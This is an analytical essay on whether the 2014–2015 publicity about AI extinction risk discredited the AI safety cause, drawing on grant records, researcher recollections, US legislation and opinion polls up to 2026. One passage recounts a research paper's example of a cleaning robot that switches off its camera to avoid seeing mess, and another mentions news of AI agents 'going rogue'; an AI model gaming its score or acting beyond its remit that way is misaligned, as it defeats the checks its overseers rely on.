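Katja Grace, who joined MIRI in 2014 and later led the large surveys of AI researchers, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about extinction had hardly considered trying to slow AI down, and that there seemed to be a "quasi-taboo" on the topic. People had given her various reasons. Some expected to lose a race to China or to a less careful company. Others thought that regulators would be too ignorant to help, that persuading enough people was hopeless, or that the effort would betray friends who worked at AI companies. A few found it painful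 to be on the same side as Luddites.

One of the people she quoted, Steven Byrnes, had combined several of these fears. He expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to leave AI researchers seeing the safety community as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". He was predicting both resentment and dismissal, which a campaigner would have to handle quite differently.

Grace had answers to most of these objections. She argued that asking AI researchers for caution was no betrayal, since they don't want to die either and, in surveys, the typical researcher saw a real chance of human extinction. Anyone who feared that campaigning would spoil the safety community's friendships could leave it to the many people outside that community. She also doubted that ordinary people were hard to convince. A make-up artist had given her a long rant about the dangers of AI, and she had never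 had trouble discussing the subject with taxi drivers. She suspected that the people who could not be persuaded were mostly intellectuals in circles close to the safety community, especially on Twitter.

Her conversations are only anecdotes, and they don't answer the argument about cranks, which is about researchers rather than make-up artists. Her reply about ignorant regulators is better. She argued that a government can slow a whole industry without understanding it, because badly designed rules slow things down all the time. Karnofsky could have agreed with this and still opposed such rules, since in 2016 he counted slower progress as a drawback. They disagreed less about what publicity would do than about whether its likely result was bad.

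In 2023, after chatbots had made AI a mainstream topic, a reader of LessWrong asked why the community had been so unprepared to talk to the public. The answers were mostly about how few people the community had and what they prioritised. A researcher who had been at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute recalled an early plan to test ways of talking publicly about extinction, which went nowhere because there was nobody to do it. The institute had dozens of subjects that each deserved its own organisation, and a typical one got about a fifth of a junior employee's time.

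Other participants remembered a distaste for persuasion. One said that people around MIRI had resisted anything like a marketing campaign because it would take time from technical work or reward bad thinking. An organiser of a 2022 contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk recalled that many on LessWrong had objected to it as too political. Another participant said people had once expected a brilliant programmer to build the decisive AI in a basement, in which case public opinion would hardly matter. Around the same time, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the risk of causing panic as another reason to avoid blunt warnings. The same writer believed that the news never discussed AI safety, so the headlines of 2014 and 2015 cannot have made much of an impression on them.

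A shortage of staff is a comfortable explanation for a failure, and people who disliked marketing may have done so partly because they feared ridicule. But none of these answers mentions the Terminator coverage or the Luddite Award. If the episode had been a famous lesson within the community, someone explaining the community's silence would have had good reason to mention it.

Grace's memories fit such a lesson even less well. In a year-by-year account from 2026, she recalled that her first survey had received a "shocking amount of media attention" in 2017. The next year she talked about AI risk on television and radio in Chile, and felt optimistic about talking to the public. She wrote the account to show that AI companies had not invented the danger to advertise their products, so she had no particular reason to defend or attack the old approach to publicity.

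Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in favour of a broader movement, states that AI safety traditionally "excluded the public by design". Insiders preferred long blog posts and private meetings with researchers, executives and policymakers, because those seemed more influential than the mainstream media. They also worried that public attention might start a race to build superintelligence. The article calls this worry justified in hindsight, because Bostrom's bestseller was part of the reason for founding OpenAI.

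The fear of a race differs from the fear of looking like cranks even more than the fear of regulation does, because it assumes that powerful people will believe the warning and want the machine for themselves. "By design" describes MIRI's 2013 plan fairly well, but it doesn't fit the Future of Life Institute, which published two open letters in 2015. The article also mentions a survey from about two years earlier in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the community's mistakes. They complained most about overly theoretical arguments and "being too insular", and a couple of them criticised the habit of dismissing public outreach in favour of technical work.

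Some people in the field still worry about its reputation. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that he opposed building a popular movement. He thought AI safety's best assets were the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He also feared that a movement that took up everyone's complaints about AI would eventually drop extinction from its demands. MIRI has instead appealed directly to the public. Soares toured to promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and spoke at a street protest in San Francisco in March 2026.

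## Whether the publicity discredited the cause

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI drew the opposite lesson from 2014, that the bluntest publicity did the most good. In *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, a chapter of his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he argued that the silence about human-level AI broke when Musk tweeted about Bostrom's book and then talked about summoning the demon, not when Hawking published his careful article in April 2014.

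### Hawking's essay and Musk's gaffe

Yudkowsky took his explanation from politics, where the "Overton window" is the range of things a politician can say without journalists reporting the remark as a gaffe. Voters take their cue from the journalists, so politicians avoid saying anything outside the window. They can keep quiet about an opinion long after most people have stopped objecting to it, because everyone is guessing what everyone else will think. Then somebody says it and gets away with it, others follow, and the window moves quickly. He thought this was how gay marriage went so suddenly from a taboo in American politics to a settled question.

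According to this account, Hawking sounded as if he was "trying hard to appear sober and serious", which suggested to people that they should be careful about the subject. Musk sounded as if he had just noticed an apocalypse and was pointing it out. Journalists got ready to report a gaffe, but the public didn't back them up, partly because of recent news about AI and partly because Musk had a good reputation.

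The two men differed in much more than tone, though. Musk ran two famous technology companies, had a huge following on Twitter, and spoke after Hawking. A better comparison is between Hawking's April article and his December statement to the BBC that AI could end the human race. Reporters repeated the December statement in their stories about the January open letter but did not use the April article. That fits Yudkowsky's view of bluntness, but Musk had already spoken by December, so Hawking might have got more attention then however he phrased his warning.

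"Silence" is also too strong a word for early 2014. Newspapers had covered the Cambridge centre in 2012, and by August 2014 Scott Alexander had seen enough articles about AI risk to write a parody of them. Musk was also ridiculed, as the Luddite Award and the Daily Dot's joke about blood chalices show, but the ridicule did him no visible harm. A year after his "demon" remark, well-known AI researchers joined him in founding OpenAI.

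Rob Bensinger supported Yudkowsky on the facts, recalling that Hawking's article had a negligible effect and Musk's remarks a huge one, but he allowed that Yudkowsky might be wrong about the reason. The two were colleagues at MIRI, so Bensinger's recollection is not a very independent check.

Someone replied to Bensinger that Musk had been reacting to *Superintelligence*, a book by an Oxford professor that Oxford University Press published and reviewers treated as serious scholarship. This person argued that without it Musk might have had nothing to tweet about, in which case the story showed the value of respectable writing. Bensinger agreed that the book had been extremely important and that its success was some evidence against Musk's approach. But he thought that only its tone was academic, that its contents were about as strange as science fiction gets, and that most later introductions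 to the subject had been much more timid.

I think the reply is right about where Musk's remarks came from, so the choice between sober and blunt warnings seems false for 2014, when each depended on the other.

### What discredit would have looked like

A cause can win attention and lose its reputation at the same time. If the publicity discredited AI safety, at least some of these things should have happened after 2015:

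- Donors and universities kept away from the research, or only the existing enthusiasts applied for the money.
- AI researchers mocked the subject as much as before or more, and few people with careers to protect published on it.
- Officials considered it too silly to discuss.
- The public became less worried, or people who heard a warning came away less worried than before.

Hasty laws, which Holden Karnofsky feared from the same headlines, would not have been discredit, but they matter to whether the publicity did harm.

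### Musk's gift and the grants of 2015

Musk's $10 million paid for the first formal grant competition in AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for about $6 million of the money, both for research projects and for new centres on policy and forecasting. It had nearly 300 applicants and funded 37 projects.

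Open Philanthropy's staff read first-round applications with help from a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May they told the institute to expect at least $1 million, and after attending the panel's meeting in June they settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest. About a sixth of the total therefore came from Open Philanthropy rather than Musk.

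The extra money also solved a problem with Musk's gift, which had to be paid out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project costing $200,000 would use that much of the first year's money and leave the same amount unspent in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy could pay for short projects, and it also got many applicants to spread their projects over a longer period.

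Several grant winners were not already enthusiasts. Manuela Veloso, who had expressed doubt at the ITIF debate that anyone would combine all human abilities in one machine, led a project on getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to answer a survey because he thought it took the existential-risk view for granted, led one on systems that detect unfamiliar situations. Grants also went to MIRI, a study of human control over weapons, and a new Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy.

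This is good evidence that respectable researchers were willing to take money from an institute known for worrying about extinction. It is weaker evidence that they shared the worry, because academics need grants and the competition covered jobs, law and the reliability of ordinary software.

Open Philanthropy also noticed that deep learning and some other cutting-edge topics were somewhat under-represented among the winners, and that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds. Its staff suspected this was because the proposals were long, the grants were small, and the organisers had told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance. But nobody at Open Philanthropy had asked the people who withdrew, so embarrassment could also have played a part, particularly in deep learning, whose leaders had been among the sceptics.

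The funder was pleased with how the coverage of the grants had gone, though it thought it was risky for a volunteer institute to have handled the press without a professional. It saw some danger that any work in the field would bring counterproductive regulation, but expected this grant to reduce that danger on balance. Karnofsky, who worked for the funder, sounded more worried about the press a year later.

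None of this shows that the headlines brought in the money. Musk had read Bostrom's book and attended the private meeting in Puerto Rico, and he might have given the $10 million even if no newspaper had quoted him. Open Philanthropy is a better test of the publicity's effect. It made AI risk a priority in March 2015, after a winter of press coverage illustrated with Terminator pictures, and then added its own money to a programme that Musk had made famous.

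OpenAI followed in December 2015, with Sam Altman as another of its founders and $1 billion in pledges, which a discredited cause would not have attracted. People who had feared a race to build superintelligence may count OpenAI's founding as a harm, but if so, the publicity caused it by convincing the wrong people, not by discrediting the cause.

### From mockery to polite indifference

Relations between AI researchers and the outsiders warning about AI risk were already bad before 2015, so any hostility that year has to be compared with that baseline. A speaker in the podcast episode *The Scouts* describes the earlier conversation as "completely dysfunctional". When outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom raised concerns, AI researchers either ignored them or felt threatened and worried about their own funding. The groups rarely talked, and each thought the other crazy or reckless.

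David Krueger, who was entering the field as a student, recalled that open mockery from other researchers had become less common by about 2016, though some hostility remained. When he told strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on some unrelated algorithm. If he asked whether they were worried, they said not really. He found these conversations surreal and felt that people were treating him like a cult member, changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

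He also remembered Yoshua Bengio going fairly quickly from calling the concern nonsense to thinking a few people should probably work on it, while Andrew Ng did not change his mind.

These are one man's memories, written down about a decade later, but they don't fit either side's account well. If publicity had made the subject more ridiculous, mockery should have increased, and he doesn't recall that it did. But people are often polite to someone they consider a crank, and a researcher who says "that's cool" before walking away hasn't begun to support the cause.

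Krueger credited part of the new respect to the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine-learning conference and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Amodei and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in June 2016. The paper describes five ways a learning system might cause an accident, using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer. If its score depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. The other two problems arise when people cannot check everything the robot does, and when it works in a different building from the one where it learned its job.

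The vase example turns Stuart Russell's argument about variables that a score leaves out into a problem any engineer could work on. The camera example illustrates the third step of Bostrom's argument, in which a machine pursues the goal its programmers actually gave it. But the paper is about accidents and hardly depends on superintelligence. People who worried about looking like cranks can fairly claim it as support, because researchers considered the subject once someone had presented it without the apocalypse. The paper also appeared less than two years after the demon remark, so the headlines had not stopped people at Google from working on the subject.

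AI risk never fully lost its association with cranks. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, recalls that the White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk from AI in 2023, before the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. That year, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* complained that in 2025 a political scientist who had just published evidence in the worriers' favour still called their concern "sci-fi doom" on social media. Ridicule and influence grew together, which the argument about cranks does not predict.

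### The laws that did not come

In 2016 Karnofsky thought premature regulation was a real risk. In 2023 American pollsters still described a federal AI regulator as an idea that some political leaders had "floated". The European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. As of 4 December 2026, almost twelve years after the open letter, the US Congress had not passed a law to control the most advanced AI.

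Congress has recently become much busier with the subject. The stages of 2026 were roughly these:

- In June, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said it did too little about the dangers.
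- In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk for the largest developers, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes.
- By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Two senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on another.
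- By early December, three serious proposals for frontier AI were on the table.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare those three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which the Trump administration in effect already requires. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

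These proposals are much stronger than anything Karnofsky was worried about in 2016, but they are hard to call premature, because the systems they would regulate already exist and the companies that build those systems warn about them. Someone who still thinks the danger is centuries away could disagree, but would have to explain why the first bill came more than a decade after the supposed panic began.

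Officials may also have ignored the subject until 2023 because it sounded silly, in which case the lack of early laws would be a sign that the publicity discredited the cause. Not every legislator dismissed it, since a British parliamentary committee heard from Huw Price in April 2016. But most legislators had not seen a machine that looked dangerous, and that alone is enough to explain why they did nothing.

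### What the public thought

Monmouth University polled 1,005 American adults by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015, soon after the most famous warnings. It asked how much they worried that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and offered four answers. Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 adults the same question in late January 2023.

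| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |

The share of people who were worried rose from 44% to 55%. The margins of error were 3.1 and 5.7 points, so the rise is probably real. Opinion about AI in general barely changed, with about four people in ten expecting more harm than good in both years. Another firm had found a similar share, 39%, in 1987.

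Nobody seems to have asked the extinction question before the headlines, so these figures cannot show whether Hawking and Musk changed any minds, though the 2015 answers offer a clue. Only 12% of respondents had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 44% of them were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. If the coverage had frightened its readers or made the warning look foolish to them, the people who followed AI news should have been noticeably more or less worried than the rest, but these differences are too small to mean anything.

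Education made a bigger difference. In 2015, 54% of people with no more than a high-school education were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. Because AI researchers and officials are nearly all graduates, this gap might be evidence that the publicity discredited the cause among them. But graduates were also more hopeful about AI's effect on the quality of life, and they may just have been more at ease with technology.

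A participant in an online discussion of the polls made a better objection, that earlier questions had primed people to worry. In 2015, before asking about extinction, interviewers described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves" and asked about lost jobs, robot nurses and armed drones that decide which buildings to attack. In 2023 they added questions about students cheating and AI-written news, and just before the extinction question they asked whether AI needed a federal regulator like the one for drugs. Priming could therefore have raised the figure in both years, and by more in 2023.

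In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults three questions, the last of which was how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The comparison with Monmouth's 55% is rough because YouGov's wording was different and starker, but nearly half of Americans will evidently express concern without first being asked a long run of leading questions.

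The other approach is to ask an open question that doesn't mention AI. Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make people more aware of such risks, does this in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. It asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who mentioned AI, robots or computers was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026. The samples are small, about 300 people from an online panel, and the group itself doesn't put much weight on the exact figure.

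In polls taken weeks apart after the warnings of 2014, 55% of Americans said extinction by AI worried them when an interviewer brought it up, but only 7% thought of it unprompted. This suggests that people had heard of the idea and set it aside, more than that it had been discredited.

By the end of 2026 the worry had reached presidential politics. In early December Hashim and colleagues reported a poll by their own publication, Transformer, which found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Voters could want a slowdown because of concerns about jobs or children, so the poll is weaker evidence of fear of extinction than the Observatory's rising figures.

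### Experiments with extinction warnings

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory tried to measure how a warning affects the person who hears it, which polls cannot show. It questioned 500 Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw a news article or video about extinction by AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

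The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items, each shown to 50 people. The average estimate rose after every item, by about 4 to 11 points. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, in which he demanded a complete shutdown of advanced AI development, produced the largest rise. After an item from The Economist, 52% of people either added AI to their list of likely causes of extinction or ranked it higher than before. For two items from Fox News, the figure was about 30%. Fewer people said they trusted Fox, and greater trust in an outlet was generally associated with a bigger effect.

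Neither study had a comparison group. Someone who answers a question about extinction, watches a video about it and then answers the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. Participants also answered immediately, and the first group's worry may have faded within days. At most, the studies make it unlikely that a blunt warning usually backfires with ordinary readers.

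Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a much stronger test. They asked whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems such as bias and misinformation, as critics have often alleged. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, and showed others five about either immediate harms or benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

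People who saw the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, they also rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. Participants in every group worried more about immediate harms than about extinction.

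Although the experiment concerned distraction, it also bears on ridicule, because a warning that sounded absurd should have lowered the ratings or left them unchanged. Its relevance is limited because the headlines resembled sober newspaper writing, without robots, and the participants were members of the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that individuals can keep both worries in mind while institutions still shift money and attention from one to the other.

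People can also believe a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The researchers advise campaigners to talk about everyday harms instead.

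Their method only ranks messages against each other, so one of the 18 would have come last even if all of them would have persuaded people to sign a petition. The result therefore doesn't show that talk of extinction puts people off, but it does suggest that Musk and Hawking, who weren't trying to start a popular movement, had picked a poor subject for one.

The finding closest to the old fear about experts comes from a survey of only 89 people. They filled in the same questionnaire before and after a talk and debate about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts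 lowered theirs and none raised it.

This is what one would expect from the argument about cranks, with the public persuaded and the experts slightly repelled. But the experts had chosen to attend and had classified themselves as experts, and there can't have been many of them. Experts have also usually heard the arguments before, so they have less reason to change their estimates in one evening.

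### Progress in AI over the same years

Almost everything that happened to the cause after 2015 could also be explained by something other than the publicity. Deep learning improved very quickly. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, three months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out, and Monmouth ran its second poll two months after ChatGPT's release. The Observatory attributed the 2023 jump in its figures to ChatGPT, and the 2026 jump to faster progress and a summer of news about AI agents going rogue.

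*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the complaint that talk of extinction produced the investment boom. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried. Crediting Musk with today's bills in Congress has the same problem as blaming him for the boom.

The publicity may also have damaged the cause before progress in AI rescued it. If AI had stalled in 2016, "summoning the demon" might now be a standard joke about technology panics, and the strangers who had become polite to Krueger might have gone back to mocking him. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2015 without Musk, or if AI had made little progress in the ten years after his remarks.

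The best period to examine is therefore from the start of 2015 to the middle of 2016, before AI impressed everybody. In those eighteen months, the grant competition drew nearly 300 applicants, a cautious funder added its own money, and researchers at Google published a paper on AI safety. A collapse in the cause's reputation would have been visible, but a smaller loss would not have been. If the jokes about Skynet deterred another hundred teams from applying, for example, there is no record of it.

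Surveys of AI researchers might have detected a loss of that size, but Müller and Bostrom finished theirs in 2013, before the episode, and Grace ran her first in 2016, after it. The two surveys also approached different groups of researchers and asked different questions.
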